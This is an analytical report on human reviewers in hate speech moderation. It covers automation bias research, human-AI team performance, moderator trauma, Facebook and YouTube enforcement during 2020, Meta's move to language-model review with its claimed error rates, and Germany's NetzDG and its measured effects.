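The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias may act on a wrong flag or overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. According to the report, the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

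Researchers have to give people bad advice about cases with a known answer to test for it directly. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) tested explanations of why tweets were or were not hateful, written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Readers found the explanations fluent and logical. But the explanations could lead people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets, compared with judging them unaided, both by labeling hateful tweets as not hateful and by doing the reverse. Showing people an argument for each side appeared to reduce the problem.

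Some of those changes of mind might have happened anyway. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainability and Hate Speech* that the readers were crowdworkers, and that people without professional experience often change their opinion of a post even when they learn nothing new about it.

The bias persists with better models, whose suggestions may be harder to resist because they are usually plausible. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers sort excerpts from community conversations by theme. Workers who saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Meta's Llama felt more confident, and they adopted the suggestions so often that the mix of labels changed significantly. In the main dataset they took 66 to 91 seconds per item, compared with 54 for workers without suggestions, but they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

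When the researchers used the assisted labels as the correct answers, the models' measured performance rose. A platform can make the same mistake if it evaluates its classifier against the decisions of reviewers who had already seen the classifier's output.

A hate speech experiment in *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) found little sign that hints from a model pull annotators towards the same answer. Annotators labelled 500 items without hints and reached a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.59 on earlier items with hints. If the hints had had this effect, agreement should have been noticeably higher with them. But the researchers compared annotators only with one another, so they could not tell whether the hints made the labels more or less correct.

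Following a machine's advice can also reduce bias if the advice is good. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, asked 50 people to judge real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review site. People who judged alone showed five biases in favour of the stronger party. Others saw suggestions that were labelled as AI-generated but that the researchers had prepared from real moderators' judgements. These suggestions weakened most of the biases but strengthened or introduced a few.

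### Tags, explanations and confidence scores

Reviewers may do better if the software shows them where to look. Calabrese and colleagues tested this with 25 professional moderators from Snapchat, who each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts were shown with nothing added, a third with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with tags on the relevant words, marking, for instance, the target of an attack and a dehumanising comparison.

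The policy rule did not change moderators' speed, and most looked at it only when in doubt. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of an average of 18.14 seconds. In eight uninterrupted hours, a moderator could read about 1,710 posts instead of 1,590. Neither aid changed accuracy significantly, even on posts with wrong explanations. This suggests experienced moderators are harder to mislead than crowdworkers, although the researchers measured accuracy against crowdworkers' labels. They also wrote the tags so that most were correct, because the best model available at the time was too unreliable. A moderator who had to keep checking for wrong tags might not save any time.

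Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) used model-generated tags in *Hate Explained*. Intent tags marked words as, for example, a threat or a derogatory remark, and group tags marked mentions of social groups. The researchers recruited 100 people through the crowdwork site Clickworker, and each judged about 63 posts. Some participants saw random highlights or random confidence scores, so that the researchers could separate the value of the information from the effect of having something extra on the screen.

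| What people saw | Accuracy | Seconds per post |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 67% | 27 |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33 |
| Random intent highlights | 66% | 38 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34 |
| Random group highlights | 64% | 40 |
| Model's confidence | 71% | 32 |
| Random confidence | 67% | 34 |

Intent tags raised accuracy by 12 percentage points but added six seconds. In an hour, a person without tags would make about 89 correct decisions and 44 wrong ones. With intent tags she would make 85 correct decisions and only 23 wrong ones. Group tags barely helped, perhaps because a mention of a group can appear in a harmless post as easily as in a hateful one. (The paper's text gives 30 seconds for group tags, while its table gives 34.)

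Random highlights slowed people down but hardly changed their accuracy. People rated them as much less helpful than the real ones, so they could apparently tell that something was wrong. They could not tell with confidence scores, and rated the real and random ones about equally. People can easily check a highlight against the words it covers, which they can't do with a score. GPT-3's persuasive paragraphs may have misled people because they also gave reasons.

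The experiment probably overstates how much the intent tags help. It used only posts on which at least four of five senior moderators had agreed, so it left out many of the cases for which platforms most need people. A tag that marks words as a threat also comes close to showing participants the machine's classification of the post. The classifier shown alongside the task was right on 70% of posts, but another classifier, trained on text with the same kind of tags, reached an F-score of 79% on the wider dataset. That figure isn't directly comparable with the participants' 79% accuracy, but it leaves unclear how much their own judgment added to the tags.

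### When the combination beats both

Even when people do better with software than alone, the software might do better still without them, so the improvement doesn't show that a company should keep people in the process. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

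People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) in tasks where people choose from fixed options, as moderators do. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one of the experiments, for example, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 69%. When identifying birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. If that is right, reviewers add least on the tasks they are worst at. Carvallo's participants with intent tags are an exception, since they did slightly worse than the classifier on their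 own but clearly better than it with the tags.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same three researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI. It finds much the same pattern, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The loss is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, which had made no significant difference in the earlier analysis. The details are less certain than the broad pattern, because AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

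Neither analysis is specifically about moderation. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer who checks every flag does. Under deferral, the software decides some cases and reviewers decide the others. Even if software makes fewer mistakes than people overall, as Meta claims for its own models, people may still be better on the cases it sends them. In the update, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, but this mostly meant giving them different parts of a task rather than different cases, and the researchers caution that other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

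Asking who is better alone also requires a standard of correctness, and on the AOL comments the answer depended on which standard was used.

### Time, workload and language

The Snapchat moderators averaged 18 seconds, but they varied widely. When they saw only the post, the fastest averaged under 7 seconds and the slowest 45, and their accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, write that moderators typically take 10–30 seconds per decision and sometimes make thousands of decisions in a shift. A quota of 2,000 decisions in eight hours would leave about 14 seconds for each, without breaks.

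Reviewers would need 295 hours to read the 58,500 flags from the earlier example at 18 seconds each, rather than 975 hours at a minute each. Eighteen seconds is long enough to read a sentence about migrants, but hardly long enough to open the thread and find that the woman on the bus was quoting someone. A strict quota could also take away the six seconds that made intent tags useful.

According to research cited by Li and colleagues, moderators with heavy workloads may also focus on certain kinds of violation and become less sensitive to others. When rules are vague and pressure is high, they tend to be stricter with people who write bluntly or in everyday language. These errors would repeatedly affect the same groups, so having three reviewers vote would not remove them.

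Language affects how much material is flagged and how many people can review it. Li and colleagues note that Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer and one of the tools OpenWeb's system uses, often gives the same content a higher score in German than in other languages. With one threshold for all languages, German-speaking reviewers would get more harmless comments to read. Tonneau and colleagues found a shortage of Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese moderators at Twitter, which leaves most flags in those languages unread.

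### Harm to moderators and the case for automation

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. About three-quarters said they encountered hate speech at work. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third scored at or above a level associated with clinical depression. In earlier anonymous surveys, the rates were higher, at 35% and 48%, but people harmed by the work may have been more likely to respond. The high response rate makes the newer figures more credible for this company. Its moderators were also younger and had spent less time in the job than those surveyed earlier, which may explain part of the difference.

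Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. They also had more symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to other people's suffering). Moderators who saw such material weekly or monthly were hardly worse off than those who saw it less often. If exposure is the cause, the harm seems to come mainly from daily exposure.

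A single survey can't establish that. The moderators themselves reported how often they found content distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more of it distressing. The survey also had no comparison group in other jobs, and half of the 89 people who had moved from customer support said moderation had improved their wellbeing.

Still, the risk to moderators is a serious argument for letting machines do more of the reading. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024), a case report on a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder, gives psychological harm as one reason automated moderation has spread. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) also presents automation as a way to prevent burnout, and proposes that moderators decide when to trust the model. Barnoy cites research in which commercial moderators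 hoped to hand repetitive "cleaning" over to machines and spend their time improving discussions.

Automation may, however, leave the most distressing material to fewer people. Suppose 100 reviewers each read 1,000 posts a day, 50 of them distressing. Software then handles 80% of the posts, none of them distressing, and the company keeps 20 reviewers. Each still reads 1,000 posts a day, but now 250 are distressing. The total exposure is the same, but a fifth as many people bear it. If the harm comes mostly from daily exposure, the remaining reviewers are worse off than they would be if a larger staff shared the same posts.

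The effect on reviewers depends on which posts the software handles. A distressing post, such as an explicit threat, may be easy to judge, while a reclaimed slur may be hard to classify even if it upsets no one. Calabrese and colleagues describe platforms that automatically remove high-confidence violations, which may spare reviewers some of the worst posts. Reviewers still get the remaining violations, users' reports and appeals, which probably include more of the cases that people get wrong.

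A company also chooses how to use the time it saves. If the company in the example kept 40 reviewers instead of 20, each would read 500 posts a day, 125 of them distressing, and have twice as long to decide on each post.

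## Facebook, Instagram and YouTube with fewer human reviewers

In March 2020, Facebook and YouTube kept their content reviewers at home because of the pandemic and had to let software make more of the decisions. Since 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has chosen to give reviewers' work to language models. The effect of having fewer reviewers is hard to isolate in either case because the software and the content people posted also changed, and in 2025 Meta changed its rules as well.

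### The shortage of 2020

The table compares the first quarter of 2020, when the shortage began only in March, with the second, when it lasted throughout.

| Measure | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech acted on, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Hate speech acted on, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million |
| Suicide and self-injury content acted on, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
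| Appeals, Facebook | usually available | often unavailable, far fewer filed |
| Videos removed under all rules, YouTube | roughly half as many | 11.4 million |
| Appeals, YouTube | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal, YouTube | 41,000 | 161,000 |

Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, reported the hate speech figures in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020). The suicide and self-injury figures come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020), and the YouTube figures come from The Jakarta Post's *YouTube video removals soar as software enforces rules* (2020) and Tubefilter (2020). Facebook counts content it acts on, usually by removing it but sometimes by covering it with a warning.

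YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes a choice between two kinds of error. The company could have removed only as many videos as its remaining staff could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. Instead it let software remove videos that nobody had reviewed, knowing that some would be harmless. In a normal quarter, its reviewers cleared millions of videos that the software had flagged. In the earlier example of a million posts, this choice is like keeping the looser threshold and dropping the review, which adds 900 correct removals but makes ten times as many wrong ones.

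To limit the damage, YouTube put extra staff on appeals. It also did not issue strikes (formal penalties against a channel) for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules.

The appeals suggest that removals became less accurate. Removals and appeals both roughly doubled, so users appealed about the same share of removals as before, just under 3%. But half of the appeals succeeded, up from one in four in the previous quarter. There were 159,000 more appeals and 120,000 more reinstatements, so about three in four of the additional appeals succeeded, if the rest succeeded at the earlier rate.

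The appeals are much weaker evidence of how many removals were wrong. The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals, which is a minimum for the error rate because most people never appealed. The 50% success rate can't be applied to the removals nobody appealed, since people whose videos were plainly harmless were probably more likely to appeal. YouTube tolerated the most mistakes on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. It gave no separate results for hate speech or suicide.

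At Facebook, appeals fell because the company often couldn't offer them. Users could still say that they disagreed with a decision. Staff looked at these responses in aggregate and restored some content, which Facebook counted as restored without an appeal. The low number of appeals that quarter is therefore not evidence that Facebook's decisions were accurate. The shortage of reviewers had removed people who would have prevented or corrected mistakes.

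### Why hate speech and suicide content moved in opposite directions

Facebook already had software that could remove much hate speech without a reviewer, and was extending it to more languages. Rosen attributes the rise to automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian in the first quarter, and in English, Spanish and Burmese in the second. The proactive rate, the share of content acted on that Facebook found before any user reported it, rose from 89% to 95%. These figures imply that users were the first to report roughly a million of the items acted on in each quarter, while the number Facebook found itself rose from about 8.5 million to over 21 million.

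Suicide and self-injury content depended more on human reviewers. In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Rosen explains that much of it is too graphic to review at home with other people around. Facebook brought a small number of reviewers back to the office to concentrate on the most harmful content, such as live videos.

Losing reviewers also reduced automated removals, because Facebook's software applies a reviewer's decision to identical and nearly identical posts. If each decision to remove a post leads the software to remove nine copies, 1,000 fewer such decisions leave 10,000 more posts online.

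However, the shortage of reviewers can't explain the whole decline. According to Gizmodo, Facebook acted on 5 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the last quarter of 2019. At that pace it would have acted on 3.3 million in January and February 2020, before it sent anyone home, but its total for the whole first quarter was 1.7 million. The number was already falling for some other reason, which may also have contributed to the later drop to 911,000.

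### Why removal counts mislead

Abril (2020), in *Hateful posts on Facebook and Instagram soar*, took the higher numbers as a sign that users were posting more hate. On the press call, a French reporter asked whether people stuck at home had become more hateful online, and Rosen answered that better detection explained the increase. The steady number of actions on user-reported posts fits his explanation, although Facebook may also have handled fewer reports because it had fewer reviewers.

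The total can't settle the matter, because it depends on three quantities:

removals = violations × recall / precision

Suppose users post 30 million hateful posts in a quarter. If the platform catches 28.8% of them and 90% of its removals are correct, it removes 9.6 million posts. The number rises to about 22.5 million if users post 70 million hateful posts, which leaves more hate speech on the platform. It also rises to 22.5 million if the platform catches 67.5% of hateful posts, which leaves less, or if the software removes millions of harmless posts and only 38.4% of removals are correct.

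The proactive rate is the share of the hate speech Facebook acted on that it found before users reported it. It is easy to mistake for recall, which is the share of all hate speech on the site that Facebook found. Facebook could have a proactive rate of 95% and still miss most of the hate speech on the site.

A better measure is prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that are views of violating posts. Platforms estimate it by labelling a sample, so it includes violations that nobody had reported or removed. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) gave Facebook's first prevalence figure for hate speech, which was 0.10–0.11%, or about one view in a thousand, for July to September 2020. Without an earlier figure, nobody can tell whether the 22.5 million actions reduced how much hate speech users saw. For suicide and self-injury content, Facebook published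 only an upper limit of 0.05% of views, and prevalence could have doubled without passing it.

Even prevalence measures how often people see violating content, not how much harm it does. A threat that only its target reads counts as a single view, however serious the threat is. Removing a suicidal person's post may protect other readers, but it does not by itself help the person who wrote it. Facebook tries to reach that person through a separate detection programme.

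### Meta's changes in 2025 and 2026

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It loosened its hate speech rules and stopped looking automatically for many less severe violations, relying on users to report them. It continued to look automatically for illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Users, often the people attacked, therefore have to see and report milder hate speech before a reviewer or a model considers it.

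In March 2026 Meta announced plans to introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for enforcement (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied reviewers. Meta said people would still make the riskiest decisions, including those about reports to law enforcement.

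By June, language models had taken over half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta was aiming for about nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) adds that the plan covers advertisements as well as posts. Its title refers to staff, but the reported target is a share of review tasks. If models take the quick cases, a company could hand over 90% of tasks and still need far more than 10% of its reviewers' time.

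The Financial Times's sources said Meta mainly wanted to save money for its AI investments. Meta denied this and said the models performed better. Some employees thought that the rollout was too fast, that the models were blocking or hiding harmless posts, and that the company lacked adequate ways to measure performance. Meta rejected these criticisms too.

In a Guardian report on 25 November 2026, staff repeated the complaints and added to them. Harrison Dupré writes in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) that employees described "skeleton teams" and tried to contact colleagues, then learned that their whole team no longer existed. They said the models often misunderstood nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Users then found it harder to reach anyone who could reverse the decision. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams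 had two-thirds or half of their former staff, but Infobae reports in *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) that Meta had cut some to a half or a third.

Meta replied that in its latest tests, the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more real violations. It also said that users could appeal, and that claims it enforced its rules according to users' politics or activism were baseless.

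The employees spoke anonymously and may have seen only part of the operation. They can credibly report that teams have shrunk or that a particular kind of post keeps disappearing, but they are less able to judge whether the models make more mistakes than the reviewers did. The company's own figures would be better evidence of that if they were detailed enough.

### Mistakes and prevalence since 2025

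Meta's integrity reports provide some figures for the whole period.

| Period | Enforcement mistakes | Reported changes in prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | Halved | Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views; violent content rose to about 0.09% |
| April–June 2025 | Down more than 75% in the US since the effort began | Violent content rose on Facebook |
| July–September 2025 | Precision over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | Nudity and violent content rose on both sites, bullying on Facebook |
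| October–December 2025 | Steady, except that a bug briefly more than doubled false positives | Violent content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%; nudity rose on Instagram |
| January–June 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | Violent content on Facebook rose to 0.20–0.21%; nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% |

The figures for early 2025 are in Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* and TechRound. Later figures are in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

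The fall in mistakes could come simply from removing less. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and then cuts its removals to 250 at the same accuracy, its mistakes fall by 75%. Social Media Today pointed out that Meta was indeed taking less action on hateful content and dangerous organisations, and called the company's summary misleading for that reason.

Precision is more informative, since a fall in removals does not by itself improve it. On Instagram it rose from a little over 87% to about 92% over three quarters, which cut the share of wrong removals by more than a third. On Facebook it hardly changed. The improvement on Instagram is consistent with Meta's claims for its new models, but it could also have happened because the company stopped removing the kinds of posts it most often misjudged. Precision also leaves out missed violations, which a stricter threshold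 for removal makes more common.

These figures cover all rules together, so precision for hate speech may be lower. Meta reported that about one in ten removals was wrong in the third quarter of 2025. That is close to the error rate Zuckerberg once admitted for human moderators, though his figure also included posts wrongly left up.

For hate speech, which Meta now calls hateful conduct, the summaries report no notable change in prevalence in any of these periods and give no figure to compare with the 0.10–0.11% of 2020. Prevalence measures only views of posts that break the rules, and Meta loosened those rules in January 2025. Some posts that counted as hate speech in 2024 may therefore no longer count, however many people see them. Users could be seeing more hostility even if prevalence is steady.

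Changes in labelling can also affect the figures. Meta attributed most of the increases in the third quarter of 2025 to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. In the second quarter, however, it had acknowledged that its efforts to reduce mistakes led to a real increase in violent content on Facebook. It attributed the 2026 increase to world events. Prevalence of violent content on Facebook has more than doubled since early 2025, and it is impossible to tell from the totals how much each cause contributed.

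### Testing the 13% and 10% claims

As Infobae notes, nobody outside Meta has verified the figures behind its claim that its models do better than people. The published statements also omit how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake and which languages it included. The claim is still plausible, because people make many mistakes and a model that reads the policy in full for every post might well make fewer.

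The meaning of "13% fewer mistakes" depends heavily on how a mistake is defined. Suppose there are 10,000 violations, and human reviewers find 8,000 of them but also remove 1,000 harmless posts. Models that find 10% more violations would find 8,800. The table shows what 13% fewer mistakes could mean in this example.

| What falls by 13% | Wrong removals by people | Wrong removals by models | Models' precision |
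|---|---|---|---|
| The number of wrong removals | 1,000 | 870 | 91.0% |
| The share of removals that are wrong | 1,000 | 942 | 90.3% |
| Wrong removals and missed violations together | 1,000 | 1,410 | 86.2% |

In the last row, people make 3,000 mistakes, of which 1,000 are wrong removals and 2,000 are misses. The models make fewer mistakes, 2,610, but 1,410 of them are wrong removals, an increase of 41%. Meta's phrase "when enforcing against violating content" fits the first two rows better. Still, the last row shows how the company's figures and the employees' complaints about wrongful removals could both be accurate.

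Both could also be accurate if models make more decisions. A system that errs 13% less often per decision but makes twice as many decisions produces 74% more mistakes.

Models can also make fewer mistakes on average but do poorly on one kind of content. Suppose a test contains 900 possible scams and 100 possible cases of hate speech, and people make 100 mistakes on the scams and 20 on the hate speech. If models make 70 mistakes on the scams and 34 on the hate speech, they make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 70% more on hate speech. Meta's tests on adult sexual solicitation give some reason to suspect uneven results, because the models made over 60% fewer mistakes than review teams and caught twice as many violations. If the 13% average comes from comparable tests, some other categories must have improved by less than 13%, and some may have got worse.

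The same applies to languages. Meta says the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but a system can process a language without judging posts in it accurately. If people err on 10% of decisions and models on 8.7%, a 13% improvement, a test in each language would need nearly 8,000 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It could need fewer if both judged the same posts. Meta can collect that many decisions in English or Spanish, but would find it much harder in a language for which it employs few reviewers, where errors are also more likely to go unnoticed.

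Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using the model. If those reviewers' decisions are also the reference labels behind the 13% figure, the test measures how closely models and ordinary reviewers agree with experts. That is a sensible standard if the experts work independently and can see the context, but a weaker one if they see the model's answer first. The result also depends on which human reviewers Meta chose for comparison, since a model would more easily outperform a contractor with 14 seconds per post than one with time to open the thread.

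Meta also has not published how severe the remaining errors are. Wrongly hiding a joke and wrongly disabling an account someone uses to run a business would each count as one mistake. A model that made 13% fewer mistakes but wrongly disabled more business accounts could leave users worse off.

It is also unclear which model the figures describe. The Financial Times reported the same 13% and 10% in June, five months before Meta attributed them to its "latest tests". Around June, Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The two models could have scored the same, but a result for one may not hold for the other.

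Meta could answer most of these questions by publishing results for each category and language, with the number of posts and the definition of a mistake. It accepted the principle of outside checks in 2020, when Rosen promised an independent audit of the figures in Facebook's enforcement reports.

### Models trained on past human decisions

Heise reports that Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' decisions on appeals. If the models learn from people, it may seem that they could at best be as good as people.

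A model can do better than the reviewers it learned from if their mistakes are random. If tired reviewers wrongly remove 10% of posts that quote abuse, such as the post by the woman on the bus, the training data contain nine decisions to keep such posts for every decision to remove one. A model that learns the usual decision will keep them all.

Systematic mistakes have the opposite effect. If reviewers wrongly remove 60% of these posts because they have no time to read the thread, a model that learns their most common decision will remove all of them, raising the error rate from 60% to 100%. A test scored against the same reviewers' decisions would count most of those removals as correct.

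Appeals have some advantages as training data because a reviewer looks again at a disputed case, but they are an unusual sample. People who don't understand the process or have given up on it don't appeal, and people whose hateful posts were never removed have nothing to appeal. Older decisions also reflect older rules, so a model trained on hate speech decisions from before January 2025 would have learned to remove some posts that Meta now allows.

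In 2020, Rosen said that the software learns from reviewers' decisions, and that reviewers measure and adjust it as language and tactics change. If models do 90% of review tasks, they will have far fewer human decisions to learn from, mostly on hard cases. Having people label random posts would help, but it would cost some of the money Meta saves.

Meta has also said that it would begin using AI to help measure prevalence. This could make measurement larger in scale and more consistent. But if similar models remove posts and measure what remains, they may share blind spots. A slur that neither model recognises would stay on the site and be missing from the estimate, which would then understate the hate speech that the system had failed to remove. People would need to keep labelling at least part of the sample to find such cases.

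### The arguments for and against replacing reviewers

Consistency is a strong argument for using models. Two moderators may judge the same post differently, and one moderator may judge it differently at the end of a shift, but a model can apply much the same standard every time. Models are also faster, and they can work in languages that almost none of a company's staff speak, where even a mediocre model may be better than no reviewer.

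Meta also lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks it considers better suited to software, which could spare people some of the exposure associated with psychological harm. In 2020, Facebook acted on less suicide and self-injury content partly because it could not ask people to review such material at home. A model accurate enough to judge that material would have made the company less dependent on reviewers working in an office.

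But consistency also makes mistakes larger. A reviewer who misunderstands a rule affects only the posts in her queue, and thousands of reviewers would rarely all make the same new mistake on the same day. A model that misapplies a rule does so everywhere until someone notices. The bug at the end of 2025, for example, briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives.

The case for replacing reviewers therefore depends on how well the company finds and corrects errors afterwards. Appeals alone won't correct enough of them. At a precision of 91%, 90,000 of every million removals are wrong. If users appeal 3% of removals, as they did on YouTube, that makes 30,000 appeals, so at least 60,000 wrong removals stand even if every appeal succeeds. Meta has promised that people will make the final decision when users appeal against a disabled account, but has made no equally clear promise for individual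 posts. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, recommended more effective appeals, with human review in difficult cases.

There is little outside evidence on what happens to users. Infobae reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The increase may partly reflect greater awareness of the group, and not all the incidents were mistakes or caused by AI. Across all platforms, users reported filing an appeal in 296 of the group's cases from 2026. The group could document a reply in only 98 of those cases, and it is not known whether a person wrote any of the replies.

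## Human review required by law: Germany and the European Union

European Union law requires all but the smallest online platforms to involve qualified staff when users complain about moderation decisions. An earlier German law set deadlines for removing unlawful posts and allowed fines for companies that missed them. Economists have studied whether the German law reduced hate crime. The evidence on the EU rule consists mostly of counts of complaints and their outcomes.

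### What Germany required after a complaint

The *Network Enforcement Act* (2017), or NetzDG, applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. It required them to act on complaints about posts that amounted to any of the existing offences it listed, such as incitement to hatred, but it created no new speech offences.

Each network had to provide a complaint procedure that was easy to find, take note of every complaint immediately and check whether the post was unlawful. If a post was manifestly unlawful, the network had to remove or block it within 24 hours of the complaint, unless it had agreed on a longer period with law enforcement. For other unlawful posts, it generally had seven days. The Future of Free Speech (2023) notes that networks could take longer if a post's legality depended on facts they had to establish, and that only systematic failures could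 lead to a penalty. The maximum fine was €50 million.

*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) describes how companies typically handled a complaint. They first compared the post with their own rules and, if it broke them, could delete it worldwide. If it didn't, they compared it with the criminal offences on the list and blocked it in Germany if it was unlawful. A post demanding that all migrants "be sent back where they came from" could break a company's rules even if it was not a crime.

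The act did not explicitly require a person to make these decisions, but its staffing rules implied that people would. Managers had to offer complaint handlers training and support at least every six months, and networks that received many complaints had to report on the expertise and language skills of their staff.

The workload was modest compared with searching a whole platform for hate speech, because reviewers only had to read what users reported. Twitter received almost 500,000 reports under the law in 2018 and removed at least 50,000 tweets. Spending one minute on each report would take about 8,300 hours, or five full-time jobs. Ten minutes is more realistic for a legal question and would require about fifty full-time jobs.

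Critics worried that networks would remove lawful posts. Under the act, a network could be fined for systematically leaving unlawful posts online but not for removing lawful ones, so deleting a doubtful post was safer. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, objected in its analysis *Germany* (2017) that the act's limited court oversight did nothing to address this over-blocking.

Germany fined Facebook for making its complaint form too hard to find. Tonneau and colleagues also cite fines of €5.125 million against Telegram, a messaging service, for lacking reporting channels and a legal agent in Germany. According to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*, the German government concluded in 2020 that it lacked the data to judge whether platforms were removing and keeping the right posts.

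### Hate speech on Twitter after the law

Jiménez Durán and colleagues collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 containing the German word for refugee and scored their toxicity with Google's Perspective. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change among users whose tweets had been in the most toxic quarter before the law with the change among other users. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, any difference between their changes is an effect of the law.

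The toxic users' average score fell by 0.073 relative to the others, or 19% of the earlier average of 0.39. That is roughly the difference between calling for "refugee scum" to be removed from Germany and saying that "these refugees" should get out. Among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), the drop was only 0.018, or 5%.

The 5% figure is probably more reliable. The researchers picked the toxic users because their tweets had scored high before October 2017. Some of these people may have been going through an unusually angry period and would have calmed down without the law, but in the data this would look like an effect of the law. The comparison of AfD followers with other users avoids this problem because it does not select people by their earlier scores.

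Both figures rely on tweets that were still online when the researchers collected them. The drop therefore combines tweets that Twitter deleted with tweets that users never wrote. It may also include hateful tweets that users reworded in ways Perspective didn't recognise. An earlier study by Andres and Slivko found that the monthly volume of hateful tweets on migration and religion fell by around 2.5% in Germany relative to Austria, where the law did not apply.

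The law does not seem to have driven users away. The number of people using Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube in Germany rose by about 8% relative to the number using Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, after adjusting for the same comparison in 35 other countries. But only one country passed the law, and a shopping site is an odd comparison for a social network, so the 8% is less certain than its small standard error suggests.

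### Hate crime after the law

To measure offline effects, the researchers used records of 10,080 incidents against refugees in 4,466 municipalities. Most were property damage, and about a sixth were assaults. They compared municipalities where many people followed the AfD's Facebook page with those where few did, before and after October 2017. Incidents fell by about 1% relative to other places for each additional standard deviation in followers per head. The preferred estimate is −0.009 with a standard error of 0.002, so the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 0.5% to 1.3%.

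However, "1%" may misstate the effect. The researchers transformed the incident counts using the inverse hyperbolic sine, and changes in the transformed values can be read as percentages only when counts are large. Most municipalities had no incidents in a typical quarter, and the average was 0.14 per municipality per quarter. If the typical change was from one incident to none, the estimate means about one fewer incident per hundred municipalities each quarter, or about 7% of the average. The researchers also found a reduction using plain counts, so the uncertainty is more about the effect's size than its direction.

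A comparison between municipalities can't show how many hate crimes the law prevented in Germany as a whole. To estimate that, Jiménez Durán and colleagues built a "synthetic Germany", a mix of 21 other countries weighted so that its hate crime rate closely followed Germany's before the law. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the mix. To check whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other countries as if it had passed the law. They report a p-value of 0.045, or 1 in 22, which is the lowest this test can produce with 22 countries, so Germany apparently had the most extreme result. Lithuania makes up 55% of the synthetic Germany, but the result also holds without it.

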